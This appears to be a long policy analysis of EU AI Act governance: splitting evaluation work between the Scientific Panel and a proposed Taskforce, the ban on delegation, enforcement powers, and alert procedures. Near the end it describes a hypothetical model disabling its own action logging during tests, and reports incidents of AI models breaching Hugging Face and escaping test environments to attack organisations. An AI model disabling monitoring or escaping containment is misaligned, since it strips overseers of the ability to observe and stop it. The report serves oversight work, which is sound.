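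The next task, advice on classifying "various" GPAI models and systems, is vaguely worded. It probably covers whether a model is general enough to count as GPAI, whether a modified version is a new model, and whether a product is a model or a system. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight language model to work on Finnish contract law, tests could show whether the result can still do a wide range of other things. But whether the company has become the provider of a new GPAI model depends mainly on the Act's definitions and on how much it changed the model. Testing plays a minor part in that decision, so P is a fair label.

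### Tools and templates

The last of the five GPAI tasks is to help develop "tools and templates", which could mean almost any software or form that the AI Office needs. Paskov and colleagues label this task TP.

Some templates are about evaluation. The paper's list of what companies should document could become a reporting form with little extra work. Other templates cover different subjects. Article 53 of the Act requires GPAI providers to publish a summary of their training data using a template from the AI Office, and the people most interested in the summary may be authors and publishers whose work is in the data. In autumn 2026 the Commission was also asking for comments on a draft questionnaire for organisations that must assess how a high-risk AI system affects fundamental rights, and experience of testing language models would not help much with that.

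TP is therefore right on average but not very useful for any particular template. Dividing the work by subject would be simpler. The Taskforce could draft the templates that describe evaluations, and the Panel could advise on the other templates without consulting the Taskforce.

This task also overlaps somewhat with building tests, because both mention tools. Software that runs a benchmark and fills in the report could come under either task, and the paper's labels would give the Taskforce a different role in each case. The choice probably matters less than whether anyone is available to maintain the software.

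### Helping national authorities and resolving disputes

All three market surveillance tasks have the label P. The first is to support the authorities at their request. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires an authority to say what it wants and why it needs the Panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account how busy the Panel is and whether other member states will get a share of its time. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints one Panel member as rapporteur to lead the task and two others as contributors to help.

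Suppose a national authority investigating the recruitment software from the earlier example finds that it ranks identical CVs differently when the applicant's name suggests a woman. The authority wants to know whether the underlying language model is the cause. The three experts would have to study that specific product and the authority's evidence. The Taskforce's standards concern GPAI models in general, so the label seems correct.

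The Panel may not be the ideal source of help either. In its call, the Commission sought expertise for the rules on GPAI models, because those rules were starting to apply. The Panel could therefore advise an authority well on the language model behind a product, but it might have few members among its 60 who know enough about medical devices to help with an AI heart monitor. A Taskforce of evaluation specialists would not add that knowledge.

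The second task is to support joint investigations by several countries. Under Article 74(11), authorities and the Commission can propose these for types of high-risk AI system that pose a serious risk in at least two member states. The Panel's support is "without prejudice to the powers of market surveillance authorities", so its advice cannot override them. Shared test methods would be valuable. If the Irish and Polish authorities tested the same software in different ways, they could spend months arguing about methods. They could avoid this by adopting a published standard, without the Taskforce having to join the investigation.

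The third task is helping the AI Office with the technical side of the Union safeguard procedure, which the Panel can do. The procedure applies when one country's authority has acted against an AI system and another country's authority objects, or the Commission believes that the measure breaches EU law. The Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. The Taskforce has a good reason to stay out of this. A company might argue that the authority relied on a flawed test, and if that test followed the Taskforce's standard, the Taskforce would be advising on the quality of its own work.

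### Preparing advice and adopting it

The labels would be more useful if they applied to stages of the work instead of whole tasks. Preparing advice means gathering evidence, running tests and writing a draft. To adopt it, Panel members examine the draft, change or reject what they disagree with, and issue the result as the Panel's view. The AI Office or a national authority then decides what to do. The Taskforce could help prepare almost all of the Panel's advice while Panel members alone adopt it.

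Even if the Panel makes all the decisions, the people who prepare its advice have a lot of power over what it says. An evaluator who runs 40 tests and reports only the six most striking largely determines what the Panel will conclude. Members would need the full set of results, including failed runs and tests that found nothing, and enough time to look at them.

The Implementing Regulation requires a majority vote for alerts but leaves the procedure for adopting other advice to the Panel's rules of procedure. It allows those rules to include a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a member objects by a deadline. This is convenient for routine documents, but a 200-page technical draft from a Taskforce might pass only because none of the 60 busy members had read it. To guard against this, the Panel could require the rapporteur to repeat a sample of the tests and record the results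 before the draft goes to the other members.

### Does the ban on delegation rule this out?

Under Article 10(1) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission appoints experts in a personal capacity, and they "shall not delegate their responsibilities to any other person". Paskov and colleagues could not have taken this into account, because the Commission did not adopt the final text until March 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that this text differed significantly from an earlier draft on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency.

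The paper's definition of T also uses the word "delegated", so on the face of it the Regulation bans what the paper proposed. There appears to be no published legal commentary on the clause. The clause has at least two plausible readings, and the arguments for both are inferences from the text.

**The strict reading** is that members must do the Panel's work themselves. The wording contains no exception for technical work, and "any other person" would include any Taskforce member who was not also on the Panel. Article 7 supports this reading. The Commission chooses the rapporteur and contributors from among the Panel's members, after checking their expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns. Members who can no longer do their task must tell the Commission, which appoints another member in their place, so they cannot find their own substitute. Members must also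 devote "the necessary effort" to the tasks they receive, which suggests the Commission expects them to do the work themselves.

Such a rule makes sense because the checks on members would achieve little if a member could pass the real work to someone the Commission had never vetted. The public can see each member's CV and declaration of interests, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who hides a conflict.

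**The narrower reading** is that members must not hand over their judgement but may use other people's drafts and tests. The clause is in an article on independence, impartiality and objectivity, directly after the sentence on personal capacity, and the Commission's call combines the two points in one sentence. This suggests that the clause is meant to stop members from sending a colleague to vote in their place or letting an employer dictate their advice. A member who reads someone else's test report and forms an independent view of it does neither.

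Other parts of the Regulation also imply that members will rely on outsiders. The Panel can hold hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence for its tasks. Its Secretariat, staffed jointly by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, supports its work. Under the call, members are also expected to comment on documents under discussion, which implies that they will not write every document themselves, although the same sentence asks them to take part in preparatory work. The Commission provided for so much outside help that the clause is unlikely to ban all of it.

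One could defend the strict reading by pointing out that the Regulation names the Secretariat and the hearings but not a Taskforce. The call offers weak evidence against that reading. It says the Secretariat's duties include processing requests "from the scientific panel for additional expertise", which sounds as if the Panel could bring in outsiders. But the Regulation describes requests from market surveillance authorities to the Panel, so the call's wording may well be a drafting mistake, and the Regulation would prevail in any case.

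The narrower reading seems more convincing. Scientists routinely take responsibility for conclusions that rest on other people's measurements, and an adviser who could use only their own data would not be much use to the AI Office. But neither reading allows the Panel to hand over a task completely, so the T label can apply only in its partial form. A rapporteur who simply forwarded the Taskforce's report would have delegated the responsibility along with the work.

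### What sharing the work would look like

On the narrower reading, if the Panel wanted a benchmark for hacking ability, the rapporteur and contributors would specify which kinds of attack matter and what counts as evidence of them. The Taskforce would build the mock networks, run the models and hand over complete logs. The rapporteur would check a sample of the runs, perhaps by having someone else repeat them, and would write or rewrite the conclusions. The Panel would then adopt the advice, amend it or send it back. At each stage, a named member could explain why the Panel believed the result.

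Confidentiality would limit this arrangement. The Panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but under Article 17 only the rapporteur and contributors can see the response, and only for a limited time. With a team of normal size, the other 57 Panel members would not see it, and neither would the Taskforce. The Taskforce could therefore test models that anyone can use, or work from public documents, but it could not help interpret confidential files the Panel obtained this way. That excludes some of the most valuable technical work, such as checking a company's account of its own tests against the raw results.

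The Commission could avoid this problem by appointing Taskforce members as its own experts to evaluate a model under Article 92. The Panel would then not be delegating the evaluation, because the Commission would have assigned it directly to those members.

Article 7(4) of the Regulation covers cases where the Commission appoints Panel members for such evaluations. The Commission must check whether the appointment could compromise the member's existing work for the Panel and, if so, give that work to another member. The concern is presumably that someone who has tested a model for the Commission may find it hard to give impartial advice on what the results mean. This is an argument for having separate people, such as the Taskforce, do the testing, and the 2024 paper does not make it.

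The effect of the clause also depends on who is in the Taskforce. If it consisted entirely of Panel members, the Panel would not be delegating to outsiders, but the same part-time experts would still be doing all the work. If it included outsiders, it would add capacity, but the clause would apply. The paper suggests that a Taskforce within the Panel should meet the Panel's criteria for expertise and independence. That would address some of the worry behind the strict reading, but it would not make outsiders members of the Panel.

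The Panel's rules of procedure could settle much of this. Article 8 requires the rules to explain how the Panel carries out its tasks and how it will apply the principles in Articles 10 to 13, including the ban on delegation. They could state, for instance, that members may use outside test results if the rapporteur has checked them and takes responsibility for them. The Panel adopts the rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the Secretariat and with its agreement, so members could not adopt a generous interpretation on their own.

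The Regulation requires the Commission to publish the Panel's rules of procedure. The Commission's page on the Panel, updated on 5 November 2026, includes the members' declarations of confidentiality and commitment but does not mention any rules of procedure. The Advisory Forum adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to the Commission. If the Panel has not yet adopted its rules, this would be a good time to add a sentence on outside technical help.

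### Duties that the Panel does not have

The ban on delegation matters only for the Panel's own tasks, and two of the Taskforce's proposed duties have no counterpart among those listed in Article 68(3).

One possible task is to vet and approve outside evaluators. The Panel helps develop methods for testing models, but judging whether a particular company is fit to use them is a different task. Since the Panel's list of tasks is open-ended, the AI Office could probably ask it for advice on what makes a good evaluator. But an evaluator that was refused approval would lose business and want to know how to appeal. The Panel is advisory and has no power to approve evaluators, so it cannot delegate that power to a Taskforce. A Taskforce would need its own legal basis to approve them, or it would have to make recommendations and leave the approvals to the AI Office.

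The Office has already started on the criteria. The scoring system it presented in July 2026 covers evaluators' expertise and their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission. The Taskforce could still improve the criteria, but it would be joining work that the Office leads.

The other duty is to audit evaluations, including the AI Office's own. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a network of evaluators had reviewed third-party assessments at a workshop that spring, to help the Commission write its rules on evaluations. The Commission told EU lawmakers that it planned no more such workshops. The Taskforce's audits would be broader than that review because they would also cover the regulator's work.

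Under Article 68(3), the Panel's role is to "advise and support" the AI Office. A friendly review of the Office's methods would count as support, and pointing out a serious mistake might be the most useful support the Panel could give. An audit is different, because an auditor chooses what to inspect, has a right to see the files and reports the findings whether or not they are welcome. The Implementing Regulation gives the Panel no right to see the Office's own evaluation files. The Office also helps provide the Panel's Secretariat and can dismiss members who break the rules on independence, so the Panel would depend too much on the Office to audit it.

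A more modest option, which would need no change in the law, is for Panel members to prepare an opinion on how the AI Office tests models. Article 7(2) lets them start tasks on their own initiative, and the Secretariat would normally have to publish the opinion. They would probably not receive a fee, because the Commission pays only for tasks that the Office has requested. They would also have to work from whatever the Office was willing to show them.

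## Which decisions must stay with the AI Office or national authorities?

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, or a market surveillance authority can give a company an order. The Panel can recommend a measure and a Taskforce could supply the evidence for it, but a provider would not break the law by ignoring them.

### Decisions about models

*Article 88* of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on GPAI models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. The main decisions are:

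| Decision | Article | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Designating a model as having systemic risk | 52 | The model meets the Act's criteria. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. |
| Demanding documents or information | 91 | The Commission needs them to check compliance, or the Panel needs them for a task. |
| Ordering an evaluation | 92 | The Office has too little information to judge compliance, or is investigating a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board first. |
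| Requiring a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | The measure is necessary and appropriate. |
| Fining a provider | 101 | The provider broke the rules, or refused information, access or a required measure, intentionally or through negligence. |

Designation matters most for models below the Act's compute threshold, because their providers have no extra duties until the Commission acts. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, these providers can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if they have new reasons. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, which the Commission then accepts or rejects. A Taskforce ranking of dangerous models would not change the legal status of a model below the threshold, even if that model ranked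 first.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing the model, although that is a harsher step. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. For these measures, its July 2026 rules on proceedings require only a *prima facie* finding that the provider broke the law, along with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

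The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of turnover, so the rule is potentially much harder on small companies. Full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

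### Providers' rights

*Article 94* gives GPAI providers procedural rights against these decisions by applying Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to appeal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before acting, but can hear the provider afterwards in an emergency. A recital in Springlex's unofficial copy of the Act describes these rights as a safeguard for cases where the Act's own procedural rights do not go far enough.

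Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, but they may not pass its contents on to the provider. The provider's own engineers might therefore never see an evaluator's confidential test questions, even though they are probably best placed to find a flaw.

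The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation, such as a request for access to the model, restarts the five years, normally up to a total of ten. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

All these rights apply to decisions. A provider has no right under these rules to comment before the Panel adopts an opinion or a Taskforce publishes a score, though it could lose customers as a result of either. If an advisory body made the real decision, the provider would get its hearing too late to make much difference. This is one of the strongest practical reasons for keeping advice and decisions separate.

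### Decisions about AI systems

National market surveillance authorities take most of the decisions about AI systems. Article 74 applies the 2019 market surveillance regulation to AI, so the authorities have the same powers as they have over other products. They can demand documents, inspect premises without warning and buy products under a false identity to test them. For high-risk systems, the Act also gives them access to training data and, when other ways of checking have failed, to source code.

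If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, Article 79 requires it to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, and must then tell the Commission and the other member states.

Authorities can also investigate together under Article 74(11), with the AI Office as coordinator. A joint investigation has no power to issue orders of its own, so if Irish and Polish officials jointly found a fault in hiring software, each authority would still have to make its own decision.

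National authorities might also disagree. Suppose the Irish authority bans the software and the Polish authority thinks the ban is unjustified. Under the Union safeguard procedure in Article 81, Poland has three months to object after Ireland notifies the other member states of the ban. The Commission then consults the Irish authority and the company and decides whether the ban was justified. If it was, every member state must take appropriate action against the software; if not, Ireland must lift the ban.

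The Commission must make this decision within six months of Ireland's notification. If Poland objects on the last possible day, only about three months remain for the consultation, any new tests and the decision. When the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision, so only a month might remain. The Panel can advise the AI Office during this procedure, but neither it nor a Taskforce could build a good new test in a month.

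### How an authority asks for the Panel's help

A national authority that lacks expertise can apply for the Panel's help under Article 14 of the Implementing Regulation, giving its reasons. The European Commission accepts requests only for market surveillance under the AI Act, so an authority could not use the Panel for an ordinary data protection case.

Once a request is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to check that it is necessary and proportionate. If the Office asks for more details, the two weeks do not start until the authority supplies them. The Office must give reasons if it refuses the request. If it accepts, any deadline for the experts' answer depends on the Panel's rules of procedure. The authority is free to disagree with the answer.

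The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows the EU to charge member states for the experts' time at the rate the Commission pays. That seems fair, but an authority with a small budget might hesitate to ask three experts to spend weeks on one product.

The AI Office's control over access to the Panel could also put the Commission in an awkward position. Suppose the Office refuses the Irish authority's request for help because the Panel is too busy. The authority relies on its own tests, Poland objects, and the Commission decides that the tests were too weak to justify a ban. The Commission would then be criticising the authority for lacking expertise that its own Office had declined to provide. A published testing standard from a Taskforce would help, because an authority could follow it without asking permission.

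### A chatbot and a hiring tool

Two products built on the same model can fall under different authorities, as ChatGPT and the recruitment firm's CV-ranking software do.

The AI Office decides about ChatGPT because OpenAI developed both the model and the system, and none of the exceptions in the European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended by the Omnibus, apply.

If the Spanish authority suspects that ChatGPT breaks the rules, it cannot open its own case against OpenAI. It can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act. If the Office plans to withdraw ChatGPT from the Spanish market, it must notify the Spanish authority first, but the authority has no veto. The Office can ask national officials to carry out an inspection on its behalf.

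The Office uses Articles 91 to 93 and 101 if a problem is in OpenAI's model, and Articles 75a to 75d, which the European Parliament and Council added, if it is in the chatbot. The second set lets the Office enter business premises in the EU, seal records and accept binding commitments from the company. It also lets the Office impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply, which is about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. The Office can investigate a chatbot more forcefully than the model inside it, because Articles 91 to 93 include no power to enter premises.

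The Commission's procedural rules for cases about models are already in force, but its rules for cases about systems were still a draft in November. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk and Andrš, 2026) broadly supported the draft's safeguards on access to the file, but called for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information and for equal treatment on time limits.

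**A national authority decides about the hiring tool**, because the recruitment firm did not develop the model and is not part of OpenAI's group. The authority can order changes to the firm's software but cannot order OpenAI to retrain the model.

The authority cannot enforce the main high-risk rules on hiring tools until they start to apply on 2 December 2027. Even then, the rules will not cover a tool that was already on the market unless the firm significantly changes its design. Tools intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Until the rules cover a tool, an applicant who suspects discrimination would have to rely mainly on equality and data protection law.

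Once the rules apply, the authority may be unable to explain a biased ranking without information about OpenAI's model. If it has made every appropriate effort to get this information, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This gives the Office influence over the case, because the authority cannot know what the Office has left out. The authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, or apply for the Panel's help. But the authority must still decide for itself whether the hiring tool is lawful.

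Small changes in the facts would move the case to the AI Office. If OpenAI bought the recruitment firm, the Office would be in charge because the two companies would belong to the same group. It would also be in charge if a very large online platform such as LinkedIn built the tool into its service, regardless of who made the model. The Office would probably be in charge too if the firm retrained the model so heavily that it counted as the provider of a new one, because the firm would then have developed both the model and the system.

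When an employer pastes CVs into ChatGPT and asks for a ranking, the AI Office supervises OpenAI as the chatbot's provider, and a national authority supervises the employer as its user.

### Why EU law limits delegation

EU case law also limits how far an institution can delegate decisions to another body. The leading case, *Meroni* (1958), arose from a scheme to even out the cost of imported scrap metal, run by the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission. The High Authority left the daily running to two bodies set up under Belgian private law, which calculated how much each steelmaker owed. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand.

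The Court had two main objections. First, the High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and submit them to judicial review, but it had not placed the Brussels bodies under the same duties. An institution cannot free a decision from legal controls by delegating it. Second, an institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", whose use a court can check against objective criteria. If the delegate has wide discretion, its choices replace those of the institution that the treaties made responsible.

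Checking whether an outside evaluator seeking approval had a contract with a provider in the past year is close to a clearly defined executive task. Under the reasoning in *Meroni*, the Commission might be able to delegate this check, but it could not delegate the decision on whether a test result raises "serious and substantiated concern", which involves far more discretion.

The Court was less strict in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. EU legislation allowed ESMA to restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, in certain emergencies. The Court rejected the United Kingdom's argument that this gave an agency too much discretion. ESMA could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also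 had to consult other bodies and review its measures at least every three months.

The Court pointed out that ESMA was a public body created by the EU legislature, unlike the private-law bodies in *Meroni*, and that courts could review what it did. The ruling therefore leaves room for a more powerful Taskforce than the one Paskov and colleagues proposed. Parliament and the Council could create an AI agency and let it restrict models under precise conditions. The Commission could not give a group of experts the same power by informally agreeing to follow all their recommendations.

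Neither case applies directly to the Panel or to an advisory Taskforce. The bodies in *Meroni* set companies' debts, and ESMA could ban trades, whereas an adviser's report binds nobody. The AI Office's role is not a delegation of the *Meroni* kind either, because the Office is part of the Commission. The cases apply by analogy if the Commission formally keeps the power to decide but stops using it. In *Meroni*, the High Authority issued the final demand itself, but it told the Court that it adopted the Brussels bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. The Court treated this as a real delegation.

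### Evaluators who act for the Commission

Article 92(2) is the AI Act's clearest example of outside experts doing the technical work while the Commission keeps the decisions. It lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including Panel members, to evaluate a model "on its behalf". The Commission decides which model to evaluate and orders the provider to give access. The experts run the tests and report their findings, and the Commission decides whether those findings justify a measure or a fine.

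The July 2026 rules allow the European Commission to select these experts through an open call, hire them through ordinary public procurement, or appoint Panel members directly. An open call may produce a standing list for later cases. A Taskforce could fit into this arrangement without any new law if its members joined that list.

Taskforce members would have to pass strict checks. The Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, has evaluated models for one before, or has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests and keep confidential information secure. These requirements would probably exclude many of the company experts whom a Taskforce within the Advisory Forum could admit. Auditing firms could also have difficulty meeting them, because their other clients are often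 AI companies.

The provider can object in writing to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high bar is presumably meant to prevent companies from delaying an evaluation by challenging the evaluator. The Commission can also dismiss an expert if serious doubts arise about their independence during the work.

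The Omnibus uses a similar arrangement for certain high-risk AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. These systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale, and the Office is responsible for it. The Commission must entrust the tests to "notified bodies", organisations officially designated to check products, which act on its behalf. It can withdraw the delegation immediately if they do the work badly. Here, as in Article 92(2), the law explicitly provides for outsiders to do the testing and leaves the Commission responsible for it. If the EU wanted a Taskforce to test models regularly, this would be a sensible way to write the rule.

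Even here, the evaluators have considerable influence. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern. An evaluator who tests a model badly and finds nothing could delay that measure. The Commission could order another evaluation, but only if someone in the AI Office noticed that the first was poor.

### When technical advice decides the outcome

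Officials can sign every decision and still leave the real choice to their advisers. This is most likely when they cannot understand the evidence, have no other source of information, or have too little time to check it. All three conditions could arise with GPAI models. If a Taskforce wrote the test, ran it and set the pass mark, and the Panel approved the result with little discussion, the AI Office might have little left to do except record the decision.

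The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Technische Universität München* (1991). The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused because a group of experts had concluded that a European company made an equivalent instrument. At the hearing, the Commission admitted that it always followed the group's opinion, because it had no other source of information. The Court found that the group lacked the necessary expertise, that the university had not had a proper chance to put its case, and that the Commission had given inadequate reasons. It declared the refusal invalid.

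The Court accepted that the Commission could rely on experts, but objected that nobody with the right knowledge had examined the university's case and explained the answer. It would therefore be risky for the AI Office to always follow the Panel unless the Panel had the right specialists for each question and the Office could explain why it found their advice convincing.

In a later case, *Pfizer* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The Council had imposed the ban even though a scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The court ruled that an institution may depart from expert advice, but its reasons must be of at least the same scientific quality as the advice. If it follows the advice, it must check that the experts' reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. The court added that scientists' expertise does not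 by itself entitle them to exercise public authority.

EU institutions also have a general duty under the treaties to state the reasons for their legal acts. Suppose a Taskforce reports that a model completed 14 of 40 tasks in a test of hacking ability, and the Panel advises that this shows a systemic risk. If the Commission restricts the model, it should give reasons beyond the experts' concern. The 95% confidence interval for the score, calculated as in the earlier examples, runs from about 20% to about 50%, so the Commission should explain why even the lower figure would be dangerous, or why it accepts the uncertainty. It should also explain how success in the test could lead to harm across the EU, how it answered the provider's objections, and why a milder measure would not be enough.

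The AI Office's explanation of its decision is only partly technical, because experts cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. If the Office can write the non-technical part only by copying from the experts' report, the experts have probably made the decision.

The duty to give reasons works only if the provider can see the evidence. Under the July 2026 rules, access to the file does not cover the internal documents of the Panel, the AI Board or the Advisory Forum, but the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The rules do not mention a Taskforce, since none exists, so its drafts might be protected only if it belonged to one of these bodies. In any case, the Commission should cite the full test report in its preliminary findings, so that the provider receives the report, apart from any confidential parts, and can challenge the method.

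Courts can correct only some mistakes. EU judges usually check that the facts are accurate, the reasoning makes sense and there is no obvious error, rather than redo complex technical assessments. A decision with convincing written reasons could survive this kind of review even if it relied on a subtly flawed benchmark or officials had never seriously questioned its conclusion.

The AI Office therefore needs some staff who can repeat a test, or at least recognise a bad one. The European Parliament and Council seem to have understood this, as the Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But the entitlement is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and does not specify a figure.

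## How should the Panel and the Taskforce keep in close dialogue?

The Panel and the Taskforce would need named contacts, a shared list of risks and tests, written questions and answers, and a fast way to report urgent findings. The Panel would have to keep to itself the vote on a qualified alert and any confidential files it obtains from a company. Paskov and colleagues recommend "close dialogue", especially on alerts, but say little about how it would work. The rules on alerts and the Panel's first months of work give a fairly good idea of what would be practical.

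### Why alerts need the most dialogue

An alert is only as good as the evidence behind it, and for many risks that evidence will come from a test. Suppose 2% of models can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. A test catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore only:

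18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

If the designers improved the test so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless models, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous would rise from 16% to nearly two-thirds. The Panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, so even 16% might justify an alert if the possible harm were serious enough. But members need to know how often a test raises false alarms, and the people who built it are best placed to tell them.

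The test designers need the Panel just as much, because Panel members may be reading reports of break-ins with stolen passwords while the test covers only unknown software flaws. The 2024 paper warns that standards can create a false sense of security, and a gap like this could be one cause. In the example above, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.2%, but only for the danger the test measures.

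Besides a jointly kept list of systemic risks, Paskov and colleagues suggest that a qualified alert could trigger an early review of the evaluation standards and of whether outside evaluators are fit for the work. This makes sense, but an alert comes late. The Panel may discuss many worrying reports for each one that wins a majority and becomes an alert, and the test designers should hear about the others too.

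### From a test result to an alert

Suppose the Taskforce tests a new model as an office assistant, and in 6 of 50 runs the model switches off the software that records its actions. The Taskforce would first look for ordinary explanations, such as an unclear instruction or recording software that crashes by itself. If the behaviour continued in new runs, the Taskforce would tell the Panel.

Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative under Article 7 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, though they would probably be unpaid. If they want information from the company, they also need a rapporteur, and they cannot appoint one themselves. Under Article 7, the Commission appoints the rapporteur in consultation with the Chair, while Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat. Neither article sets a deadline, so a slow appointment could delay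 work that members are otherwise free to begin.

The rapporteur needs the support of a third of the Panel's members, or 20 of 60, to ask the AI Office for a company's documents. The request must name the rapporteur and contributors and state its purpose. It must also show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the documents, and that their amount, type and level of detail are limited to what is necessary.

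Outsiders who do not know what records a company keeps will find it hard to write a specific request for them, and the Taskforce could help a great deal. A company could easily refuse a request for "all safety tests". The Taskforce's engineers could suggest asking instead for the logs of every internal run in which recording stopped early, along with the instructions and permissions the model had. They could draft this request from their own results without seeing anything secret.

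The AI Office has two weeks to decide on a request once it is complete. If the Office asks for more details, the request does not count as complete until the rapporteur supplies them. The Office must consider the company's trade secrets. It can refuse the request, but it has to give reasons. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request. The Office reports regularly to the AI Board on these requests and its decisions, so member states would notice if it refused often.

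The Office can still withhold the company's reply from the Panel if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk. To get access, the rapporteur must promise to use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how the team will protect it. If the Office grants access, the rapporteur and contributors can read the files through a secure system, and they can ask for more time if they justify it.

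An alert can rest on either a concrete risk at EU level or the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The first ground fits this example better, because a model that disables its own monitoring is a problem however much computing power went into it. The Taskforce could write up most of the facts that the alert must contain, including what happened in the 44 runs in which nothing went wrong.

An alert needs 31 of the Panel's 60 votes. If only a team of three has seen the company's files, at least 28 of those 31 votes must come from members who have not. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, so if 15 members miss the vote, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%. The Taskforce's own results could matter a lot, because all 60 members could read them.

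The Panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which also lets it correct or withdraw the alert, for instance if the Taskforce later finds a bug in its test. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require measures, and it must inform the AI Board before it acts. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

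The Regulation requires the Office to give reasons for refusing an information request but, oddly, not for closing an alert, which is more serious. If the Office acts on an alert, the Secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure. The Taskforce could then test whether the company's fix works.

The whole process could easily take ten weeks: two for the Office to consider the information request, three for the company to answer, two for the team to study the reply, one for the vote and two for the Office's decision. Only the Office's two-week limits come from the Regulation, and the other figures are guesses. Skipping the information request would save seven weeks. Since the Panel needs only reason to suspect a risk, it could often send the alert based on the Taskforce's tests and leave the Office to demand the logs.

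### The Panel's first real case

The Commission once expected alerts to play a large part in enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor GPAI models between August 2025 and August 2026, before it had its full investigative powers. But the Panel had no members for the first ten months of that period, so nobody could send an alert.

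The Panel's first case arose from two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts convened by the United Nations, assessed the Hugging Face breach before the EU's Panel discussed it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the group's co-chairs, also sits on the EU's Panel. The group's brief, published on 21 September and summarised in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The experts were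 more worried about current training methods than about overlooked basic cybersecurity, the obvious explanation for the breach. They said these methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Panel held its special meeting on the incidents on 9 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of technology, told members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. One topic was security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)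 reported that same day on the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

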